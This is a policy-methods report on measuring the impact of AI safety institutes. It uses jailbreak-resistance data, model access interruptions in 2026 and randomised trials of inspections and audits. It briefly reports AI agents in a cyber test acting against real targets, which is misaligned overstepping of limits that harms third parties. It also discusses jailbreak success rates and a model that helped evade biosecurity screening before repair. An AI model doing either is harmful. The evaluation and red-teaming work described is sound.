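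*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the safety centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes clear that it rates how open and checkable system cards are. It compares the document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, and does not evaluate the models. A company could do well in such a review by thoroughly documenting an alarming result. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra discloses that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Disclosing this counts in favour of OpenAI's openness, even though the finding itself counts against the model's safety.

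Raters would prefer to compare test results, but Stanford's report found that companies rarely publish them in a common form. Combining the available results into one grade makes the comparison even less reliable, because it can hide weak safeguards. If one company scored 90 for its documents and 30 for its safeguards, and another scored 60 for both, each would average 60, although the first company's customers would be much less safe. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, resistance to attack and disclosure separately, as they do in their own review of ten models.

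Ratings are more useful for measuring an earlier step in the logic model, when companies change what they do. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need. An evaluator could record which of those practices each developer follows now, then check again in a year. Without the first record, the institute could later claim credit for practices that were already in place.

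### Forecasts with and without the institution

None of these indicators shows what would have happened without the institution, but forecasters can at least estimate this directly. An evaluator can ask them how likely a serious AI-assisted attack is by 2030 if the UK institute keeps its access to new models, and how likely it is if the institute closes. If the typical answers were 4% and 5% (invented figures), the forecasters would be estimating that the institute removes a fifth of the risk.

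Only one of those two futures will happen, so if the institute stays open, no one will learn whether 5% was a good estimate for the world without it. The forecast for the world with the institute will also be hard to check, because very different estimates of a small risk can get almost the same score. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and no attack as 0. If there is no attack, a forecaster who gave 4% scores 0.0016 and one who gave 1% scores 0.0001, though the first thought an attack four times as likely.

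The wording of the condition can also distort the answers. Forecasters asked to imagine that the government has closed its institute may assume that it has also stopped caring about AI risk and dropped other protections. The gap between their two answers would then include the effect of those protections. The question should give a reason for the closure that is unrelated to the risk, such as a budget error, and state that everything else stays the same. The evaluator should also separately report the answers of people whose jobs or grants depend on the institute.

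Forecasters could build a track record by answering questions about smaller, nearer events. For each new model, an evaluator could ask them how likely outside experts are to find a universal jailbreak within ten hours of work, both if the institute tests the model before release and if it does not. Institutes do miss some models, as the British one may have done during its 17 days without access in 2026, so some forecasts of each kind could be scored within months. Whether the tested and untested models are otherwise alike is a separate problem, which calls for comparison groups. Forecasters who did well on forty such questions would deserve more trust when they estimate the institute's overall effect, though skill at predicting jailbreaks a few months ahead may not carry over to predicting catastrophes in 2030.

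### When the baseline moves

All these measures need a baseline, and AI progress keeps shifting it. In the December 2025 report, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that the length was doubling "every few months" and that the pace had increased.

As a simple illustration, suppose that the risk of harm doubles every eight months, along with the length of these tasks, and that an institute keeps the risk at half of what it would otherwise be. After eight months, the risk is back to its level when the institute opened. After three years, it is 11 times as high as at the start, compared with 23 times without the institute. An evaluator could also describe this success as an eight-month delay, which would give hospitals and banks eight more months to repair their systems before each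 new level of danger arrived. If the risk doubled every four months, the same institute would delay it by only four months.

GPT-6 Astra shows both movements. It was the first OpenAI model to reach what the company calls "Critical" cyber capability. In tests by the security company Irregular, it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, in a test that left out the filters OpenAI adds in its products. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. If attackers made the same number of attempts on each model and these results carried over to real use, Astra would still be more dangerous if each successful jailbreak led to more than 4.8 times as much harm. The true threshold is probably lower, because OpenAI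 notes that the prompts were designed to break its earlier models.

Open models, which anyone can download, also limit how long a safeguard on a closed model stays useful. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A lasting repair to a closed model was therefore probably less useful in 2026 than a year before. This gap would itself be a good indicator, because it shows how much time defenders have to prepare.

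The methods used to measure risk also change. The institute found that letting AI agents use more computing power raises their measured ability and alters how fast the most advanced models seem to improve, so two evaluators who allow different amounts of computing power could report different trends for the same models. The institute's testers are also improving. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says that whenever the defenders have made progress, the attackers have come up with more sophisticated methods. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

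Testing old and new models with the same attackers would separate the two kinds of progress. The hours in this table are invented.

| | Model from 2025 | Model from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers using their 2025 methods | 7 hours | 21 hours |
| Testers using their 2026 methods | 2 hours | 6 hours |

An institute that tested only the current model each year would report 7 hours and then 6, which looks like a slight decline. Each row of the table shows that the safeguards had become three times as hard to defeat, and each column shows that the attackers had become three and a half times as fast. The drop from 7 hours to 6 is the better guide to the danger the public faces, but the rise from 2 hours to 6 better shows whether developers' defences have improved. To fill in the lower left cell, testers need access to last year's model with last year's filters, so developers would have to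 preserve both.

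## Comparisons where nothing was randomised

Testing old and new models with the same attackers would show how much safeguards have improved, but not how much of the improvement an institute caused. To estimate that, an evaluator needs models that the institute did not test, and a good reason to think that the tested and untested models would have developed similarly without the testing. Institutes do not pick models at random, so evaluators have to use comparisons that arose for other reasons.

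### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group that received something with the change in a group that did not:

effect = (tested after − tested before) − (untested after − untested before)

Suppose an institute starts testing some developers' models but not others', and an outside team measures how many hours an expert needs to defeat each model's safeguards.

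| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested models | 1 hour | 7 hours | +6 hours |
| Untested models | 1 hour | 4 hours | +3 hours |

The estimate is (7 − 1) − (4 − 1) = 3 hours. An institute that looked only at the models it tested would see a gain of 6 hours and might claim credit for all of it, even though the untested models gained 3 hours without its help.

Both groups start at 1 hour here, so comparing only the final figures, 7 and 4, gives the same answer. If the untested models had gone from 2 hours to 5, that comparison would give 2 hours, but difference-in-differences would still give 3 because it accounts for the untested models' higher starting point.

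The estimate is right only if the tested models would also have gained 3 hours without the institute. Statisticians call this the *parallel trends* assumption. Evaluators can't observe what would have happened without the institute, so they can only look for support in earlier periods. The assumption is more plausible if the two groups changed by similar amounts for years before testing began, though something else could still make them diverge in the month that testing starts. Testers have measured AI safeguards for only a few generations of models, so there is little history to check.

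The way institutes choose models is a reason to doubt the assumption. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, which are the systems developers have the most reason to protect anyway. If the tested models would have gained 5 hours on their own, the institute added only 1 hour, but the method would estimate that it added 3.

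The answer can also depend on whether improvement is measured in hours or as a multiple. Suppose the tested models had gone from 2 hours to 8 and the untested ones from 1 to 4. Measured in hours, the institute again appears to have added 3. But both groups took four times as long to defeat as before, so in proportional terms the institute added nothing. An evaluator should decide before seeing the results whether safeguards would normally improve by a fixed number of hours or by a fixed multiple. A multiple seems more realistic, given how widely attack times varied in the institute's 2025 comparison.

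### Related designs and the shortage of cases

An *interrupted time series* follows one group over many periods and compares what happened after an event with a projection of the earlier trend. If attack times rose by half an hour every quarter and last stood at 2.5 hours, the projection for the next quarter is 3 hours. An actual figure of 4 hours would suggest an effect of 1 hour. This design needs no comparison group, but it works only if nothing else likely to affect the outcome happens at the same time as the event. The UK institute opened in the same month as the Bletchley Park summit, so either could have caused a change in developers' behaviour that began then.

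*Synthetic control* combines several cases into an artificial comparison. To study Britain, an evaluator might find that a weighted average of two other countries' records, 60% one and 40% the other, closely matched Britain's record before 2023. The evaluator would then use the same weights from 2023 onwards to estimate how Britain would have done without its institute.

All three designs are less reliable when there are few cases. Suppose three developers have testing agreements, three do not, and the three with agreements improve most. There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if agreements made no difference. With two developers in each group, it would occur one time in six, and with one in each, half the time. Only a few companies make the most advanced models. Adding more models from the same company helps less than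 it seems to, because those models share engineers, methods and often safeguards.

The usual check on a synthetic control estimate is to pretend that each comparison country founded the institute and see how often the method finds an effect at least as large. With nine comparison countries, Britain's effect can at best be the largest of ten, which would happen by chance 10% of the time even if the institute had no effect.

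### Two interruptions in 2026

A *natural experiment* is an event outside the evaluator's control that exposes only some cases to an institution's work. It can make a comparison more convincing if it was unrelated to how safe the models were. Two events in 2026 might qualify, because each stopped some of the UK institute's testing for a while.

AISI itself created one of these comparisons when it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in a cyber test acted against real targets. On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

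The US government caused the other. Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

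The figure of 17 days for this interruption matches the gap between those two newspaper reports, but the institute had missed a model earlier. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. Counted from then, the interruption lasted about 40 days. The end date is also unclear, because the Telegraph reported that developers were free to share models again, not that they had done so.

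A senior official explained the request to Politico by saying that the US wanted to make its own systems secure before sharing the models with partners. This stated reason matters to an evaluator because, if a company had instead withheld a model knowing its safeguards were weak, any later difference between tested and untested models would partly reflect that weakness.

### Which models the institute missed

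The table lists the main releases by OpenAI and Anthropic between July and November 2026 for which there is evidence about UK testing, along with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| Model | Released | Did the UK institute test it before release? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-July | No | The institutes published their results a week after release |
| GPT-5.6 | July | Yes | The institute found jailbreaks in every round |
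| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | The institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | OpenAI and the institute both published results |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports that Anthropic did not confirm |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports that OpenAI did not confirm |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Probably not | It came out during the interruption |
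| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear | Developers were free to share models by then |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Unclear | The institute published cyber results two weeks later |

The entries for 22 September come from Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relies on Politico's sources. AISI's posts up to 26 October include no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Their absence is consistent with the press reports but does not confirm them, because AISI does not publish every test. AISI reports its GPT-6.2 Astra results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers three OpenAI models, and promises tests of other companies' models later.

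GPT-6 Astra looks like an exception to the White House's request. The official described the request to Politico as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", yet the UK institute tested Astra before release. American agencies may have finished with Astra first, in which case OpenAI could share it without breaking the policy. Or OpenAI may have shared it before receiving the request. The White House had asked for a delay, not a ban, and a delay prevents UK testing before release only if the model comes out before the delay ends.

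Release dates don't reliably show which models the interruption affected, because testers work in the weeks before a release. In the autumn, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before OpenAI released it. On the same schedule, the UK institute would have needed Opus 5.5 by 31 August, more than three weeks before Politico's report. An evaluator who treated only models released during the 17 days as untested would put only Sonnet 5.5 in that group. They would wrongly count Mythos 5.1 as tested, and probably Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna too.

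### The closest pair

The best-matched pair in the table is Anthropic's model of 1 September and OpenAI's of 3 September. Because they came out two days apart, the news, the attackers and the state of research were the same for both. Each also has a predecessor from the summer, so an evaluator could take the improvement from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and subtract the improvement from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but it has stricter safeguards and is open to the public.

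To do this, the evaluator needs one measure for all four models, which the companies don't provide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI reported how often Astra refused a fixed set of jailbreaks. FAR.AI's toolkit failed to break either older model. If it failed on the newer two as well, all four would get the same score, "more than $14,000", and the evaluator could not tell which company had improved more.

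Astra may belong in the untested group too if the outcome being compared is the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI lists the UK institute's work on Astra under alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and under how well people can monitor its reasoning. The outside jailbreak results came from four private teams rather than the institute.

The untested models had safeguards that the institute may already have helped to improve. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model also uses them, and its cyber safeguards are comparably robust to those of Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested, so it had presumably tested the earlier ones. When the institute lost access in September, Anthropic stopped getting new findings from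 it but kept the fixes it had already made. A comparison might therefore show no effect from the interruption even if the institute's earlier work had been very useful.

American testing also continued. The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by early August, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026), and the purpose of the September request was to have US agencies test models first. The interruption could therefore show, at most, what British testing adds to American testing. Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the Americans tested.

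Comparing models from a single company would remove the differences between Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra but reportedly not GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released 19 days later. But if a test of Astra led OpenAI to repair a filter, it would have good reason to apply the repair to Sol and Luna too. The better OpenAI responded to the institute's findings, the smaller the difference between Astra and the other two would be.

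A simple before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows. It came out while the UK institute's access was interrupted, and it was the first Sonnet model with the cyber safeguards Anthropic had reserved for its best models, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026). It beat Anthropic's own flagship on a programming test, so it probably got the safeguards because Sonnet had become capable enough to need them. But someone who compared it with the previous Sonnet would find that safeguards became stronger when the UK institute lost access.

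### The testing pause as a comparison

The institute's pause also lets us compare two kinds of safeguard on one model. Only the highest-risk cyber tests stopped, so the institute could keep looking for weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model released during the pause took 9 hours to jailbreak on biology, up from 5 for its predecessor, and 6 hours on cyber attacks, up from 3. The estimated effect of testing would be (9 − 5) − (6 − 3) = 1 hour. The same company built both safeguards, so differences between companies cancel out.

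GPT-6 Astra, released during the pause, is the obvious candidate, but its "Critical" cyber rating gave OpenAI a strong reason to work harder on cyber safeguards than on biological ones. The parallel trends assumption would therefore fail, and the extra work could hide any benefit from testing.

The pause was also narrower than it sounds. The incident arose in a test of what AI agents could do with internet access, and pausing such tests would not necessarily stop anyone from trying to defeat a filter. The AI Security Institute still ran its simulated cyber tests of Astra during the pause, though it did less cyber testing of the model than usual.

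For cyber safeguards, the overlap between the two interruptions is a further problem. Astra came out during the pause but not during the loss of access. Access returned about ten days after the institute resumed most of its work, and no model in the table came out in those ten days, so the table has no release affected only by the loss of access. Evaluators who study biological safeguards can ignore this overlap, but they still face every difficulty with the September models.

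The interruptions do provide good evidence about the first step of the logic model. The institute probably missed five models in four weeks, and could not have prevented that by changing its methods. Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait for it and were apparently willing to release advanced models without a British test, which suggests that they regard the test as useful but not essential. If developers had needed the institute's approval, by law or for their reputation, releases would have stopped when its testing did.

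### Other comparison groups

Evaluators could also look for comparisons that don't depend on a lucky event, but two problems are likely to invalidate them. *Selection* means the groups differed from the start in ways that affect the result. *Spillover* means the institute's work also reaches the group that is supposed to go without it.

Comparing developers that have testing agreements with developers that don't fails mainly because of selection. A company that already takes safety seriously is more likely to invite testers, and would probably have better safeguards without them. An agreement also doesn't guarantee good safeguards. All four developers in FAR.AI's comparison have agreements with the US centre, yet breaking some of their models would cost over 240 times as much as breaking the weakest. Some of those models may be older than the agreements, but differences this large between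 signatories would hide any plausible effect of signing.

The dates of the agreements allow a slightly better comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with the US centre before Google, Microsoft and xAI did, so an evaluator could check whether the later companies caught up after signing. But the comparison group would be Anthropic and OpenAI, which may still be benefiting from their own agreements. If, to use invented figures, testing adds 1 hour a year to the resistance of their models and 2 hours a year to the resistance of the new signatories' models, the estimated effect would be 1 hour instead of 2. Companies may also sign when they are already planning to improve, which would make the effect look too large.

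Selection also rules out comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Anyone who downloads an open model can train its safeguards away, so its developer has less reason to build strong filters and no reliable way to repair them later. Another protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective for open protein models but might not survive further training. If closed models turned out to be harder to misuse, the main cause would be that their developers control the servers, whether or not an institute had tested them.

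Comparing countries with and without an institute fails because the benefits spill over. The same few models are sold almost everywhere, so when the UK institute gets a filter repaired, people in a country with no institute benefit just as much. Suppose the institute reduces the risk of an AI-assisted attack by 10% in Britain and by 10% everywhere else. Difference-in-differences would estimate its effect as 10% − 10% = 0, even though the institute had reduced the risk worldwide.

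The institutes increase this spillover on purpose. The ten members of their international network completed a first common guide to good testing practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Britain also signed a joint statement with Germany in June, although Germany belongs to the network only through the European Union. It would be hard to find a country with advanced computing that had no contact with any institute's work.

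Comparing countries could still be useful for work that is meant to affect only one country. If an institute advises its own government on protecting hospitals, an evaluator could compare how quickly hospitals there and elsewhere fix known software vulnerabilities. There would be less spillover between countries, but selection would still be a problem, because a government that founds an institute may also spend more on cyber security.

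### When private evaluators do the testing

A model that the UK institute did not test may still have had plenty of outside testing. Anthropic had METR examine both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names an organisation called Frontier Design. *Substitution* occurs when others do work that the institute would have done, and it changes what a comparison measures.

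| Outside testers | Serious flaws still open at release |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20 |
| Institute only | 10 |
| Private evaluators only | 8 |
| Both | 5 |

The institute removes 10 flaws if there are no private evaluators (20 − 10) and 3 if there are (8 − 5). Both figures are correct, but a minister deciding whether to keep the institute open needs the second, because private evaluators would still be there if it closed. The two kinds of tester together remove 15 flaws (20 − 5), so a result of 3 doesn't mean that testing does little.

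Substitution can also distort a natural experiment. If a developer responds to the loss of one tester by hiring another, the models that the institute misses get extra testing from someone else, and the institute's effect looks too small. There is no sign that Anthropic did this in September. It used METR again in November for Mythos 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so METR's work looks more like routine testing than a replacement for the institute's.

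METR's test of Opus 5.5 would in any case have been a poor replacement for the UK institute's. METR tested whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. Its work also didn't cover whether a stranger could use the model to break into a network or make a weapon, the area where a government institute expects to contribute most. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests, worked without pay, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary before agreeing to the final text.

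SecureBio comes much closer. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. Government institutes cite this kind of repair as evidence of their own value, and here a private organisation prompted one within weeks.

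It is less certain how much protection the repair added. Versions with the full set of safeguards had already refused these requests, so the public would have been exposed only if the filters had failed. The same uncertainty applies to many of the institutes' own findings, because they also often test with some protections switched off.

Private testing expanded just as the UK institute regained its access. On 15 October, four days after the Telegraph's report, Anthropic announced that it had given METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations work inside the company. If November's models turn out to have fewer flaws than September's, the return of the UK institute's testers and the arrival of embedded testers will explain the improvement equally well.

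Evaluators could avoid some of this confusion by recording who examined each model, for which risks, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, instead of sorting models into "tested" and "untested". The record for Opus 5.5 would list ten business days of outside testing for its effect on AI research and, if the press reports are right, no testing of cyber attack or biological weapons risks by the UK institute. Once developers have released enough models that differ from it mainly in those two entries, evaluators could compare them.

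## Randomised trials of inspection, auditing and training

Two AI models that differ mainly in who tested them may also differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how worried each developer was about cyber attacks. Random assignment solves this problem. If an evaluator draws lots to decide which 100 of 200 models an institute tests, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of worried developers. The same holds for any other trait, including those the evaluator never thought to measure. The untested models then show what would have happened to the tested ones without the institute, apart from chance differences, which shrink as the number of models grows.

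An AI safety institute can randomise parts of its own work. Researchers have already run trials of this kind on safety inspections, pollution audits and training for civil servants. They cannot randomise which countries have an institute, because governments make that decision for political reasons. Such a trial would also include few countries, and those assigned no institute would still benefit from other countries' institutes.

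### Drawing lots for workplace inspections

Inspectors often visit a workplace because something has gone wrong. After an unusually bad year, injuries tend to fall back towards normal whether or not an inspector comes, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of inspections. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that match similar workplaces or adjust for their differences can be highly inaccurate. (OSHA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, regulates workplace safety in the US.) An AI institute would have the same problem if it chose models to examine just after a widely reported jailbreak.

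Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had no such inspection. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or cut jobs.

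Levine (2012) was a little generous in telling Congress that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors could also skip some workplaces that the draw had selected, and some of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The U.S. Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore classes it as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence "moderate". Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which gave the reviewers some confidence in the result. An AI institute that chooses models by lottery could avoid this weakness by keeping a list of every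 model in the draw.

OSHA, the US federal workplace safety regulator, ran an inspection programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. For many of them, it used a lottery each year to decide which to inspect. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, Arnold Ventures' description of a study it funded, 13,251 workplaces were in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result just missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

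The 3% understates what an inspection does, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had selected, and within three years it also inspected 24% of the others. The lottery therefore changed the share inspected by only 56 percentage points. A rough correction is

3% ÷ (0.80 − 0.24) = 5.4%

Arnold Ventures estimates 4% fewer injuries, or 0.8 fewer per inspection, because it corrects only for workplaces that were selected for inspection but never inspected. It notes that most inspections in the control group came later, which makes a full correction difficult.

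In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period explains little of the increase from the estimate of 0.8 over four years, because the reduction per year also rose, from 0.2 to nearly 0.5. Most of the difference must come from how the researchers calculated the effect. The 3% figure follows a plan they fixed in advance, so they could not have picked the method after seeing which gave the best answer.

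The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), another randomised evaluation, found no statistically significant effect from either inspections or warning letters. It notes that the programme may still have an effect, though one unlikely to lie outside the estimated range. The trial also had problems with its data and with how officials carried it out. Together, the studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, probably between 3% and 9%. Inspections look cheap even at the low estimate. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, so if an inspection prevents 0.8 serious injuries, OSHA spent about $4,250 per injury avoided, and if it prevents 2.4, about $1,400.

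These trials would also understate the effect if an inspection at one firm made its neighbours more careful, because some of those neighbours were in the control group. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) looked for this among workplaces in the same area and industry and found small declines in injuries, none statistically significant. Spillover is likely to be a bigger problem for AI, where one repair can protect many models.

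### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high emissions may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested new rules over two years. They randomly assigned about half of all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to these rules.

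For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other factories paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees, which was often too little to cover proper measurements. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

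The table shows how often readings for one air pollutant fell just inside the legal limit, at between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings | Independent readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factories under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Factories under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for this pollutant, but 59% of the independent readings were above it. Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

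About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, most of which stayed over the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance, so a regulator that counted only compliant readings would have missed most of the benefit.

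The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. A few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The trial changed four things at once, so it cannot show which mattered, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. After the trial, Gujarat began introducing random assignment of auditors, according to a grant report on Grantome.

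AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, and even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient if it wants to keep its access. A government institute could copy the trial's repeat visits by retesting a random fifth of the findings that private evaluators report, even if developers still chose the evaluators. More accurate reports might still lead to fewer improvements than in Gujarat, because the UK and US institutes have no authority comparable to that of the Gujarat regulator, which can close factories. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the factories in the sample.

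### More inspections, barely less pollution

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random set of factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that these factories complied only slightly better than the others. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution barely fell. The regulator could have published an annual report with twice as many inspections and more violations, and readers would not have known that pollution was almost as high as before.

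One reason is that finding a violation often had few consequences. In the audit trial's records, factories with readings less than 1.5 times the limit received a closure warning or lost their utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Extra inspections that mostly found moderate violations therefore gave factories little reason to change. An AI institute could get the same result if it doubled its testing but found only flaws that developers felt safe to ignore.

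The other reason is that the extra visits were poorly targeted. The regulator normally concentrates on factories it suspects. Half of the factories get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the regulator assigns itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the trial's own results. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues think OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

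A randomised trial can underrate an institution that is good at choosing its targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute's tests remove three serious flaws from each model its staff are most worried about and one from a typical model. A trial that picks models at random would give an estimate of about one flaw removed per test, though the institute's usual tests remove three. To avoid this, the institute could test the most worrying models as usual and choose at random which of the others to test. The result would then apply only to those other models, but they are also the ones staff are least sure are worth testing.

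### A trial of an evidence office's own work

Evidence offices run trials of other people's programmes far more often than of their own. The UK's Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, is an exception. It runs the Evaluation Academy, a five-day course that trains government analysts to teach evaluation methods to colleagues. *Evaluation Academy 2025* (Evaluation Task Force, 2025) describes a *waitlist trial* of the course, in which everyone gets the programme but a lottery decides who gets it first. Departments nominated 118 eligible civil servants for 63 places in July 2025. The other 55 were due to take the course that November and served as the control group until then.

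| Outcome | How the unit measured it | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in teaching evaluation | Two self-ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 | +0.84 points | 0.60 to 1.08 |
| Size of professional network | Number of people in government whom the participant would feel comfortable asking for advice | +8 people | 2 to 14 |
| Knowledge of evaluation | Share of test questions answered correctly | +3 percentage points | −1 to 7 |

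This is a careful trial. The unit published its plan in advance, drew lots within each department so that the two groups had a similar mix of departments, and got final answers from 114 of the 118 people. It also kept seven people in the training group for the analysis even though they never attended. Dropping them could have biased the result, because people who find time for a course may differ from people who don't.

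The outcomes are less convincing than the design. Participants could name about seven people before the course and roughly twice as many afterwards, but they had just spent five days in a room with dozens of other evaluators, and the increase doesn't show that they will ask those people for help. The trained group also rated their own confidence under supervision on the last day of the course, while the control group answered online over the following four weeks, so some of the trained group may have felt they ought to report progress. Confidence rose much more clearly than knowledge, partly because participants already knew the subject and the course was about how to teach it.

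No one measured whether the participants later taught well, or whether their departments did better evaluations. The control group was on a waitlist to take the course four months later, so the unit would have had to make some people wait longer to measure lasting effects. An AI institute that trains testers could copy this design but use a better outcome measure, by giving both groups a model with known flaws and counting how many each person finds.

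### What an AI safety institute could randomise

At least four parts of an institute's work would suit a lottery. The numbers of cases here are rough assumptions for planning.

| What to randomise | Unit | Outcome | Cases a year | Ethical limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which models get a second testing team | A model | Whether an outside team finds a serious flaw after release | 10 to 20 | Every model still gets the usual tests, and the most worrying ones get a second team without a draw |
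| Which flaws staff plant in which test copies | A planted flaw | Whether testers find it in the time allowed | 50 to 150 | The public never gets access to these copies, and testers know that some flaws are planted |
| How reports present findings to developers | A finding | Whether a repair passes a retest after 30 days | 50 to 100 | Both versions contain everything engineers need, and urgent findings skip the draw |
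| Which smaller developers get help first | A developer | Share of a fixed set of attacks that the safeguards block | 20 to 40 | The wait is short, and anyone with an urgent problem goes first |

The number of cases limits what each trial can detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, each group needs roughly

8 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

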